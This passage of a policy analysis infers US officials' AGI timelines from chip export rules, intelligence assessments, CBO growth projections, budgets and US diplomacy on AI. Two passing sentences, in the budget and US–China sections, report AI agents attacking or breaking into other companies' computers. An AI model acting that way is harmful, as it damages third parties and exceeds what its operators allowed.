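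- The chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out.
- The total number of units shipped to China and Macau is no more than half the number of the same product shipped to American customers for use at home.
- The sale does not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need for similar or better chips.
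- An independent laboratory in the United States tests a sample of the chips before export.
- The buyer screens its customers, including those who would use the chips remotely.

The performance limits are just above the MI325X's performance. BIS appears to have chosen them to fit two existing products, and they don't correspond to any estimate of how much compute a dangerous model would need. The rule's stated aim is to ensure that China's advanced computing does not exceed the "capabilities or supply capacity" of the United States, a much weaker goal than "as large of a lead as possible". The H200 is a generation behind the B200, and a Chinese company would need about 2.3 H200s to match one B200, so Trump's officials had more or less returned to the sliding scale that Sullivan abandoned.

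Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in the bureau's announcement that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". This applies the Action Plan's idea of winning by having the largest ecosystem to sales to a rival. It would be an odd reason for selling chips to a competitor if one AI model were about to make everything else irrelevant, so the H200 decision is some evidence that the officials who made it did not expect that to happen. The strength of this evidence depends on what they believed about Chinese chipmakers.

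### When denial pays off

Suppose that a rival country has half as much AI computing power as the United States for as long as American companies sell it chips. If they refuse, it starts with 15 percent of the American level, and its own chipmakers raise that share by 20 percent a year. (All of these numbers are invented, and the 50 percent has nothing to do with the limit in the H200 rule, which applies to one product at a time.) After t years of denial, the rival's share is

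15% × 1.20ᵗ

which comes to 22 percent in year 2 and 93 percent in year 10. It passes 50 percent, the share the rival would have had by buying American, after

ln(50/15) / ln(1.20) ≈ 6.6 years

If a decisive AI capability arrives in year 2, denial will have left the rival much weaker than sales would have. If it arrives in year 10, denial will have made the rival stronger. The answer depends heavily on how fast its chipmakers improve:

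| Growth of the rival's share each year | Share in year 2 | Share in year 10 | Share passes 50% after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 24% | 25 years |
| 10% | 18% | 39% | 13 years |
| 20% | 22% | 93% | 6.6 years |
| 40% | 29% | Over 100% | 3.6 years |

Suppose two officials both want only to keep the rival's share low when AGI arrives. One expects AGI in four years and thinks that under denial the rival's share would grow by 40 percent a year, reaching 58 percent by then, so she votes to sell. The other expects AGI in 20 years and thinks the share would grow by only 5 percent a year under denial, reaching 40 percent, so he votes to deny. An observer who assumed that people deny chips because they expect AGI soon would misjudge both officials' timelines.

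An observer who knows what an official thinks about substitution can still learn something about timing from the official's decision on chips. Suppose the official expects 20 percent growth and considers only two possibilities, a decisive capability in year 2 or in year 10. Denial then lowers the rival's expected share only if the official gives the early date a probability of more than about 60 percent. With 5 percent growth, denial is better at either date, so the observer learns nothing about timing from the decision. An official who thought an early loss would be much worse than a late one might also deny chips as a precaution, even if they gave the early date a probability well below 60 percent.

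The controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to slow the growth of China's own production, so they extend the period in which denying China chips is worthwhile. Someone who expected AGI in 2040 could therefore consistently support both kinds of control. The Biden administration used both, so its policy is weaker evidence of a short timeline than a ban on chips alone would have been.

The example also assumes, as the advocates of selling must, that American sales hold back Chinese production. If Beijing would build up its own industry at the same speed anyway, sales give the rival more chips, and denial is better whatever the date. Sacks himself gave a reason to doubt this assumption. By January 2026 he was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 and outfoxing the American strategy, according to a headline quoted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy,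 2026). If China is turning down good chips to protect its own chipmakers, American sales won't make it dependent on them.

### What BIS approved in 2026

BIS was fairly generous with licences. The Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) describes a House Foreign Affairs Committee report on licences for the H200 and MI325X. By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 chips for companies with Chinese ties, across 21 applications. That was about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million chips Nvidia and AMD had requested. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. The Pentagon has identified all three companies as having ties to the Chinese military.

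Few of the chips seem to have reached China. Nvidia described its shipments as limited, and in November it said they had stopped despite the approvals. But deliveries also depended on Beijing and Nvidia, so the approvals are a better guide than deliveries to what American officials were willing to accept. Tencent's 150,000 chips could have done the computing for a model like GPT-4 in about four days. Officials who signed that licence could have thought that Tencent would otherwise buy from Huawei, or that the model that mattered would need far more chips. They probably did not believe both that a Chinese company with a large cluster might build AGI within two years and that the United States could still prevent it.

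Enforcement had been loose in the meantime. On 31 May BIS confirmed that companies need a licence to sell advanced chips to a foreign subsidiary if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese firms may have been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences during an 18-month gap, although Trump officials disputed whether there had been one. BIS's January rule had already set a presumption of denial for licence applications involving such subsidiaries, which supports the officials. If there was a gap, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the government regarded every advanced chip in Chinese hands as a step towards losing a race that would end soon, but it could also have arisen because BIS is a small office with too much to do.

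Renting chips abroad was a bigger loophole. A Chinese company that can't import a chip can pay to use one in a Malaysian data centre, and BIS had long advised that renting out computing power did not count as an export. A November 2026 rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP in total to companies that are headquartered in China or owned by one that is. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, citing TechCrunch, puts this at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Data centres that already exceeded the limit for such customers had 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster adds that chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, because buyers there might pass them on, though qualifying American-owned companies are exempt.

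The threshold shows that officials were worried about large general-purpose models. At the rate used above, 750 chips would take about 13 months to do 10²⁵ operations, half the number used to train GPT-4. A company below the limit could run models for its customers or train small ones, but it could not train anything near the frontier. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use, so its drafters had little interest in most commercial computing. This supports the view that they thought large general-purpose models were important, but leaves open whether they expected AGI in 2028 or only more effective espionage and hacking.

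It is also unclear whose expectations the rule reflects. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies don't normally announce that someone else wrote their regulations, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interpreted the statement as a sign of a split over whether to issue the rule. Inferring a single American timeline from the rule therefore requires choosing between the expectations of the officials who wrote it and those of the officials who issued it.

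The rule's timing had an obvious immediate cause, as it came out days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned amid a scandal linked to Megaspeed, a Singapore company whose computing power Chinese firms use remotely. The administration did not give up on chip sales. The day after the announcement, Trump said that selling chips below the most advanced level was "a good thing, not a bad thing", as quoted in CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. Four days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said no further restrictions were necessary.

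In the same rule, BIS formally removed most of the AI Diffusion rule, including the control on the weights of closed models. Officials who expected one of those models to become an AGI soon would presumably have wanted to keep that control. But they may have considered it useless, because American companies don't want to export their most valuable files and spies wouldn't apply for a licence to steal them.

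### Bills to tighten the controls

Members of Congress from both parties have wanted stricter rules than Trump's. BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it clear authority over rented computing power, but then claimed much of that authority through the November rule without waiting for Congress. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act of 2025 would make exporters build location checks into chips. Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act would give American buyers first claim on scarce chips. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out in December. A month later, BIS included a similar condition in the H200 rule. Representative Brian Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block chip sales to China much as it can block arms sales.

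These bills would be useful to people with almost any expectation of when transformative AI will arrive. The SAFE Chips Act, which Senators Pete Ricketts and Chris Coons introduced in December 2025, is more informative about timing because it sets a time limit. It would require the Commerce Department to deny export licenses for chips more advanced than those China could already buy for 30 months. If it had passed immediately, the ban would have lasted until mid-2028.

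In the worked example, a temporary ban is the right policy for someone who thinks that the next few years are decisive and that denial loses its value later. It also suits a senator who wants to reverse Trump's decision but can't get the votes for a permanent ban. Thirty months is not an obvious choice for that senator, since the ban would end before Trump's term does and leave him free to allow sales again. Still, the number could be a compromise, since legislators often agree on one because nobody objects to it.

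### Military use, money and magnets

Military competition explains most of the record, even if officials had no expectations about AGI. BIS cited it in 2022, 2023 and 2025, under both Biden and Trump. Better chips help a military design weapons, read intercepted messages and guide drones, and officials can't easily tell which Chinese companies will share their chips with the Chinese military. A lead in chips is useful for these purposes every year, so this reason for the controls hardly depends on when AGI arrives.

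It explains the exceptions less well. In January 2025 the White House was willing to let banks and telephone companies in China use chips for general-purpose applications, even though an officer could use a bank's chips to simulate a missile. It objected to the training of advanced AI. The November 2026 rule makes a similar distinction for recommendation systems. Officials in both administrations seem to have thought that frontier models posed a special danger. That belief is about how much AI will matter, and only indirectly about when.

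Revenue can explain Trump's decision to allow H200 sales, but not the controls themselves. If each of the 879,868 approved chips had sold for $30,000 (an assumed price), the 25 percent fee would have brought in about $6.6 billion, less than a tenth of one percent of annual federal spending. The companies would have made about $26 billion in sales, so their lobbying is a better explanation than the fee, though Trump may simply have liked the idea of collecting one.

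Bargaining with China best explains the sudden reversals. In July 2025, Lutnick said the government had made H20 sales part of a trade deal over the magnets that American factories need from China. A president who expected computing power to decide the balance of power within four years would have been foolish to trade it for magnets, unless he thought the chip was too weak to matter. That view was reasonable for the H20 but much harder to hold about the H200 in December, since American companies were still training and running frontier models on chips of the same generation.

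## Intelligence assessments, economic projections and budgets

Officials can have many motives for allowing or blocking chip sales, but some federal offices have the job of forecasting. The intelligence agencies tell the President and Congress which threats to expect. The nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects the economy and the federal budget ten years ahead for Congress. If these forecasters thought that transformative AI was a few years away, their work would probably include a judgement or a number reflecting that. CBO's published estimate for AI is small, and the intelligence agencies' best-known public judgements about AI are mostly about China.

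### The annual threat assessments

The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) publishes an Annual Threat Assessment, which reflects "the insights of the entire IC" (the intelligence community), according to ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). In 2024 the agencies warned that AI and biotechnology were developing and spreading faster than companies and governments could set rules for them. This warning compares the pace of AI with that of regulation, which is slow, so it would be true even of a technology that was improving only moderately.

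In the 2025 edition, the agencies wrote that China was seeking to displace the United States as the top AI power by 2030, as reported in Dawn's *China poses top military, cyber threat to US*. The Chinese government set that target in a 2017 national AI plan, before anyone had built a large language model. The agencies were describing China's goal, which could be met even if no one had built AGI by then.

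In 2026 the agencies called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and noted that militaries were already using it in combat, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). They described China as "the most capable competitor". Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, saw a structural shift in which AI, quantum computing and advanced chips had become the main components of national power. The agencies described AI's importance in stronger terms than in earlier years, but their language doesn't indicate whether they expected the technology to mature in, for example, 2028 or 2060.

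The threat assessments are also a poor place to look for expectations about AGI. The 2024 edition mainly covered threats over the following year, so an analyst who expected AGI in 2030 would have had no obvious reason to mention it. The companies closest to AGI are mostly American, but the intelligence agencies study foreign actors and do not normally publish judgements about what American companies will build. Even with a very good estimate of Chinese AI, Congress would learn only when China might reach AGI, which could be a year or more after an American company did.

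If the agencies did publish a judgement about AGI, it would be easier to interpret than most official statements, because their analytic standards assign probability ranges to terms such as "likely" (55 to 80 percent) and "very likely" (80 to 95 percent). Ben Buchanan's "quite likely" has no such definition. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a provision that would write these standards into law.

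### What Congress has asked the agencies to assess

A National Intelligence Estimate is the intelligence agencies' most authoritative product, a joint written judgement that records where they disagree. Representatives Vindman and Pfluger introduced a bill to require one on Chinese AI on 18 December 2025, the day Trump signed the defence act that created the Pentagon's AGI committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *China AI Threat Assessment Act* (2025) would direct the DNI to cover AI systems that Chinese entities develop or use. AIP's tracking page, *China AI Threat Assessment Act of 2025* (2025), lists no action on the bill after its introduction.

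Other members have tried to get similar assessments from other departments. The U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026) would require several department heads to report on China's advanced AI within 180 days and then once a year for three years. In June 2026, the House Rules Committee posted an amendment to the annual defence bill that would set up a group of Pentagon analysts to continuously monitor China's and other adversaries' progress towards AGI.

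| Measure | Who would report | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1535 | Pentagon committee | Paths to AGI, and adversaries' pursuit of it | Law; report due 31 January 2027 |
| China AI Threat Assessment Act | Director of National Intelligence | Chinese AI systems | Introduced December 2025 |
| House foreign-affairs spending bill | State Department | China's progress towards AI that does research and improves itself | Draft, April 2026 |
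| Defence bill amendment | Pentagon analysts | Adversaries' progress towards AGI | Proposed June 2026 |
| China AI Power Report Act | Several departments | China's advanced AI | Bill text, August 2026 |

The draft spending bill comes closest to the question of take-off. According to The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities* (2026), it would require the State Department to report on China's progress towards "autonomous research capability" and towards AI that can "self-improve performance without human intervention", and to compare it with American systems over the same period. The House Appropriations Committee evidently considered these abilities important to track. The State Department is an odd choice for measuring them, but the bill funds it, so the committee could give it instructions. The department would use public benchmarks, which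 measure China's progress to date, so it could write the report without making predictions.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* orders studies of drones near the borders, secure mobile phones and spying on NASA, but none of AGI. The Senate's bill for fiscal year 2027 has eleven sections on AI, covering matters such as labelling AI output that helps to choose targets, testing models before release, sharing threat information with AI companies, and researching whether the agencies' own AI could escalate a crisis by accident. None of them requires an estimate of when AI will reach any level of capability.

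One section of the Senate bill concerns the long-term value of AI. It would require the DNI to assess the risks at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licensed an export of advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or model weights. The Senate Intelligence Committee reasoned that a single bad decision could degrade American advantages "for years". If this had been law in early 2026, it would have covered all 21 applications that BIS approved for H200 and MI325X chips. Senators who wanted the rule must think that chips exported now will still matter in some years, but people with almost any timeline for transformative AI could believe that.

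A secret estimate may exist. The committee attached a classified annex to its bill, as it does every year, and Congress can use such an annex to request studies secretly. The House and Senate bills would both stop intelligence employees from using nonpublic information in prediction markets, so outsiders would not learn the estimate from betting odds either.

The most specific public forecast about AI from a serving intelligence official came from Michael Ellis, the deputy director of the CIA. In April 2026 he said that "AI co-workers" would be built into all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years (Semafor, *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans*, 2026). An outsider with the right clearance could check this forecast around April 2028. But the CIA had already produced a report with no human involvement, so Ellis was mostly predicting how fast his agency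 would install software. The term "co-workers" also suggests that he expected human analysts to still be working there.

### What CBO projects

Economists state their expectations in numbers, which makes them less ambiguous. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that the economy will grow by an average of 1.8 percent a year, after inflation, from 2027 to 2036. CBO's main projection includes no mass unemployment, with the unemployment rate falling from 4.6 percent in 2026 to 4.2 percent in 2032.

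In January, CBO (2026) listed the adoption of generative AI among the factors that would support growth in 2027 and 2028. CBO estimates that AI will add about a tenth of a percentage point to growth each year, according to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office’s Updated Projections*. Fortune (2026) reported that this would make output 1 percent higher by 2036 than it would have been without AI. CBO presented the gain as partly offsetting slower population growth.

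CBO also estimates potential growth, which is how fast the economy could grow if it used its workers and capital at their maximum sustainable rates. Potential growth averages 2.1 percent a year from 2026 to 2030 and falls to 1.8 percent from 2031 to 2036, because output per worker grows more slowly in those years. A forecaster who expected AGI around 2030 and quick adoption by businesses would have projected faster productivity growth after 2030. Although CBO now counts generative AI as a source of growth, its growth projections for the later years are generally the same as those it made in January 2025.

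A tenth of a point is so small that it is worth comparing with what a more dramatic technology would do. CBO's figures imply that the economy produces about $31.8 trillion in 2026. Output after ten years of growth at g percent is

31.8 × (1 + g/100)¹⁰

in trillions of 2026 dollars, which gives the following.

| Growth a year | Output after ten years | Compared with CBO's projection |
|---|---|---|
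| 1.8% (CBO) | $38.0 trillion | |
| 1.9% (0.1 point more) | $38.4 trillion | 1% higher |
| 3.0% (the administration) | $42.7 trillion | 12% higher |
| 4.8% (3 points more) | $50.8 trillion | 34% higher |

The extra tenth of a point of annual growth would add nearly $400 billion a year to GDP after ten years, which would be hard to notice on a graph. The extra three points would add almost $13 trillion a year, about two-fifths of what the country produces now. The resulting growth of 4.8 percent a year for a decade would be remarkable for a rich country, though some people who expect AGI think growth could be several times faster.

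### Does a low projection mean disbelief?

CBO has to project what would happen if tax and spending laws generally stayed the same. This rule stops it from assuming that Congress will tax robots or pay for retraining, but it doesn't stop it from forecasting what AI will do to productivity. CBO has already included an effect from AI and could have chosen a bigger one. The rule therefore doesn't force CBO to be conservative about AI's effect on productivity, though people often cite it in reply to the suggestion that CBO doesn't believe in transformative AI.

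CBO's forecast covers economic developments only up to 3 December 2025, so it leaves out everything AI companies released in 2026. Its economists also rely on past data, which include no example of a machine that can do most office work. They have a professional reason for caution too. If CBO assumed a productivity boom, projected deficits would shrink, and members of Congress would find it easier to vote for tax cuts and new programmes. If the boom then didn't come, the government would be left with the extra debt.

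The most important reason is that a central projection can hide a large chance of something extreme. CBO aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes. Suppose that AI will either add 3 points a year to growth, with probability p, or add almost nothing. If CBO's 0.1 point were an average over both futures, p could be no more than

0.1 / 3 ≈ 3 percent

But if the 0.1 point is a median, meaning the actual outcome is as likely to be above it as below it, then p could be 10, 25 or even 45 percent and the published figure would hardly change. Readers therefore can't tell from the main projection alone whether a forecaster finds transformative AI absurd or gives it a 40 percent chance.

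CBO's uncertainty ranges narrow this down. It sees a two-thirds chance that the economy's growth in current dollars, averaged from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036, will be between 2.7 and 5.1 percent a year. The midpoint is 3.9 percent. A boom that added 3 points a year would have to last about five years to lift the twelve-year average from 3.9 to 5.1 percent:

12 × (5.1 − 3.9) / 3 ≈ 4.8 years

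So if a boom of that size started before about 2032 and continued, the result would be above CBO's range. There is a one-third chance that the result falls outside the range. If half of that chance is on the high side, CBO's range implies at most about a one-in-six chance of such a boom, and probably much less. If the possible outcomes followed a normal curve, a boom lasting from 2027 to 2036 would have about a 2 percent chance.

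This is the closest CBO's published figures come to a probability for transformative AI, but CBO based the ranges largely on how much the economy has varied in the past and may never have estimated the odds of an AI boom. An AI boom could also push prices down, in which case output could rise much faster than its value in current dollars. And AGI could arrive in 2029 without any boom by 2032 if the rest of the economy was slow to use it, so CBO's figures, though evidence about transformative AI, are only weak evidence about AGI.

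### The White House and the Federal Reserve

The administration is more optimistic than CBO, assuming growth of 3.0 percent a year rather than 1.8 percent, according to AEI. Lawder and Cowan reported for Reuters that officials projected growth of 3 to 4 percent for 2026, and that there were predictions that first-quarter growth could exceed 6 percent as investment in factories and AI data centres rose.

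The forecast for 2026 depends partly on AI, but through the construction of data centres, which adds to GDP even if the AI inside them turns out to be disappointing. Another reason the 3 percent assumption is weak evidence is that Trump's first budget, released in 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT, also assumed that growth would reach 3 percent and stay there. His administration would probably have used the number again whatever it thought about AGI. Presidents of both parties like high growth assumptions because such assumptions make their policies look cheaper.

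In January 2026 the President's Council of Economic Advisers published a paper titled "Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence". The title refers to the period when the countries that industrialised first pulled far ahead of the rest. People compare AI with the industrial revolution when they think it may be transformative. But the original divergence took more than a century, so an economist can make the comparison without expecting much to happen before 2030.

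The administration wanted the Federal Reserve, the central bank, to lower short-term interest rates, and one of its main arguments was that AI would raise productivity. If workers produce more each hour, the argument goes, companies can meet rising demand without raising prices, so the central bank doesn't need high rates to keep inflation down. Kevin Warsh, then Trump's nominee to chair the Federal Reserve, had adopted the same argument, according to Kitco's *US budget deficit to grow to $1.853 trillion in FY2026, CBO says* (2026).

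CBO draws the opposite conclusion about rates from faster productivity growth. It expects interest rates to stay above the average of the past decade, partly because of federal debt and partly because productivity will be rising faster than it did then. A standard formula in economics shows why:

r = ρ + θ × g

Here r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is how impatient people are, g is how fast their consumption grows, and θ is how quickly they value extra consumption less as they consume more. People who expect to be much richer in ten years want to borrow and spend now, and companies want to borrow to invest, so lenders can charge more. If θ is 1, an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth raises the rate by 0.1 points, and an extra 3 points of growth raises it by 3.

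Both arguments can be right over different periods. A modest improvement in productivity may hold inflation down for a year or two. But someone who expected transformative AI by 2030 would usually expect interest rates to go up a lot, and would find it strange to offer AI as a reason for cutting them. Warsh's argument therefore fits an expectation of good, ordinary productivity growth better than one of AGI. (It also suited the President who had nominated him.)

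In June 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published a chart by two of its economists showing American income per person since 1870 and several possible futures. In one, AI adds a little to growth for ten years. In another, AI surpasses human intelligence and income rises almost vertically. In a third, AI causes human extinction and income falls to zero. The economists wrote that there was little evidence for putting much weight on either extreme, and they attached no probabilities. CBO's alternative scenarios have been much less extreme, with productivity growing about half a percentage point a year faster or slower than in its main projection, a difference of about 5 percent of output after ten years.

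The Dallas chart shows that a federal economist can include superintelligence in a publication without embarrassment. But it doesn't commit the Federal Reserve to anything, and economists at a regional bank have more freedom than the people who prepare official projections.

### The budget as a statement of belief

If Congress confidently expected transformative AI, it would presumably argue about the national debt very differently. CBO projects that federal debt will rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 120 percent in 2036. If growth were 3 points a year higher, GDP in 2036 would be about a third larger, and the same debt would come to only about 90 percent of it. There would also be more tax revenue. At the share of GDP that CBO expects the government to collect in 2036, 17.8 percent, the additional output would bring in

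12.8 × 0.178 ≈ $2.3 trillion a year

which is about nine-tenths of that year's projected deficit in 2026 dollars.

The actual gain would be smaller because interest payments would rise with interest rates. The government might also collect a smaller share of income if AI shifted income from wages to profits, because it depends heavily on taxes on pay. Even so, a legislator who was sure of such a boom could stop worrying about the deficit, and one who gave it a 30 percent chance would at least want to know how it would affect Social Security. CBO's *Outlook for the Budget and the Economy* notes that members of Congress have asked what could make deficits and debt lower than projected, and that the director's answers covered economic growth. However, members would have reason to ask this whether or not they had AI in mind.

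In March 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. In its budget request that month, the Pentagon asked for about $1.8 billion for AI, about 180 times as much. This gap could suggest that the government sees AI as a military tool and doesn't take the dangers of very capable AI seriously.

But testing a model costs much less than putting AI in aircraft, because it mostly takes a few dozen skilled people and some computing time. A government that took AGI very seriously might spend $200 million on testing and still spend many times more on weapons. The amount spent on testing is therefore better evidence of the government's expectations than its ratio to weapons spending. An office with $10 million can't hire many researchers at the salaries AI companies pay, and officials who expected to be examining something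 close to AGI within five years would have had good reason to ask for more. Many in Biden's White House may have wanted to, but Congress decides how much money such an office gets.

The intelligence agencies seem to be getting more money for AI. They requested $81.9 billion for the national intelligence programme in fiscal year 2027, but the breakdown is secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it is for AI. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) said its version of the intelligence bill would significantly increase funding for frontier models in intelligence and cyber work. This money buys access to models, which an agency would want if it found the models of 2026 useful. Buying access would be a strange way to prepare for AGI in 2040, but it would also make sense if AI stopped improving next year.

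The Energy Department's expectations are harder to infer from its budget, which covers only part of its Genesis Mission because AI companies are donating much of the computing power.

Officials have relied on agencies' existing retraining money to help workers. Suppose that AI put 5 percent of the labour force, or about 8.5 million people, out of work and that the government spent $10,000 on retraining each of them (the 5 percent and the $10,000 are invented). This would cost $85 billion, a little over 1 percent of annual federal spending. Congress could find that sum in an emergency, as it found far more during the pandemic, so the absence of a fund today doesn't show that members think mass unemployment is impossible. But the absence is easier to explain if most members expect, as CBO does, that unemployment will be 4.2 percent in 2032.

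Budgets have also not matched officials' statements about AI. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy stating that moving too slowly was now a greater risk than moving imperfectly. *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, says "the budget did not follow" and accuses Washington of calling AI a national security imperative while trimming the agencies and funds that would make it one. Kozlowskyj also expected the 2026 threat assessment to pressure the government to reconsider its cuts to research.

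Timing explains some of this gap. Agencies start work on a budget about a year and a half before the money becomes available, so their 2026 spending mostly reflects what officials thought in 2024 and early 2025. If someone in the Pentagon became convinced that AGI was coming in the summer of 2026, when AI agents were breaking into other companies' computers, the first full budget to reflect that would be fiscal year 2028's, which begins in October 2027. An official who expected AGI in 2028 could find the normal process too slow to be much use, and would have to ask Congress for emergency money instead.

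## What Washington tells other governments

Foreign governments have to judge American expectations from what officials say abroad and from the agreements the United States is willing to join, because they can't read the classified annexes to American directives. Since February 2025, Trump administration officials have told them that AI will change the world and that no international body should control it, but have seldom said when they expect this to happen.

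### Paris and New York, 2025

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance tried to move the discussion "from safety to opportunity", in the words of Kratsios (2026), *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. About 60 countries, including China, then signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain declined. The two governments seem to have had nearly opposite reasons, as Vance had warned against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the text did not address national security enough.

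The official index lists AI as one of more than 50 subjects in Trump's speech that September, *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City* (2025). The Security Council debated AI the next day, 24 September. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Council that AI could surpass people in most cognitive tasks within five to ten years (2030 to 2035), according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, said superintelligence was "on the horizon".

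Later in the debate, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, predicted "revolutionary applications for war and for peace" and said that AI would define the future of economic growth and national security, according to a United Nations transcript. He said the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, and he listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations that endanger progress. These objections don't depend on whether Bengio's dates are right, since people with any timeline can think the United Nations would manage AI badly.

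China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, wanted the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI. The day after the debate, the UN launched a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes as an annual meeting on subjects such as safe development and the gap between rich and poor countries. The first meeting opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026. The dialogue has no power to limit anyone's AI, so American opposition to it is better evidence of what officials think of the United Nations than of what they expect from the technology.

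### The refusals of 2026

Kratsios repeated the refusal in New Delhi in February 2026 and offered other governments American technology. Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance* reports that he called complete self-sufficiency in AI unrealistic for any country. He told governments not to put off joining the global market until they had "tried and failed" to build everything themselves. The offer reflects the Action Plan's idea of a race to have the largest ecosystem, with other governments as the customers. An official who expected AGI within two years could still have made the offer, but it appeals to buyers because of the years of ordinary use they would get from the technology in their own offices and industries.

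Jacob Helberg, who had said as a member of the China commission that Beijing was racing towards AGI, was an under secretary of state by June. According to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), he was highly sceptical of international frameworks but said the administration was talking with allies about how to respond together to certain security threats. The administration was therefore willing to coordinate on AI, but only with allies and on specific harms.

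Trump made AI a prominent subject of his next General Assembly speech, on 22 September 2026. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* quotes him as saying that the United States led China "by a lot" and that "whoever wins, superintelligence wins". He mocked warnings that AI could "kill us all" and refused to stifle a technology that he said many people believed could become bigger than the industrial revolution or the internet. AI that big would be transformative, but he attributed the belief to "many" people and didn't say when it would happen.

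The next day Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence". He was less dismissive of danger than he had been a year earlier. He listed government measures, including testing new models with the companies and setting up clearinghouses for software flaws. He believed these steps would keep the frontier moving safely, and he saw "not a reason to pause its further development", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*. His argument that national measures are enough is easier to believe about the hacking tools of 2026 than about a system that outthinks every government, so he may not have had such a system in mind when he said "superintelligence".

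In the same session, however, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for international cooperation and said that no single country or company should dominate AI. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, described them as going to the United Nations to ask for the oversight that Trump had just rejected. A foreign diplomat judging how fast AI was advancing would have had good reason to give the two executives more weight than Kratsios, since they had seen the unreleased models. But they also had a commercial interest in making their companies' technology seem powerful.

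### A dialogue with two names

The United States has been more willing to deal with China directly. In 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". Anthropic had recently prompted this worry by holding back a model called Mythos for fear that hackers would exploit it.

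Chinese and US officials discussed AI again during trade consultations in September (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, China Daily, 2026). Xi then visited Washington for three days, ending on 25 September. The White House announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

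The channel is meant to help calm a serious incident, but the announcement gave no starting date and didn't specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other, as InfoCom, a Greek technology site, noted. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company in July, so both governments could want such a channel without expecting AI to become more capable. The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, to deal with weapons they already had.

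The two governments used different names for the talks. The White House called them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. China's foreign ministry announced a dialogue on AI. When asked about the US term, the ministry did not endorse it. It said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and that all parties could discuss the matter further.

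The difference matters more abroad than at home, because translations may drop the capital letters that mark the official label. Chinese has no capital letters. Greek does, but InfoCom still translated the name as a single ordinary word for superintelligence, and so reported that the two countries had opened talks on superintelligence. A foreign analyst who didn't know about Trump's renaming could easily conclude that the White House thought machines far beyond human ability were close enough to need diplomacy.

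Trump set limits on the agreement almost at once. At the time of the September meeting, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That week, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi's greater openness to managing its risks.

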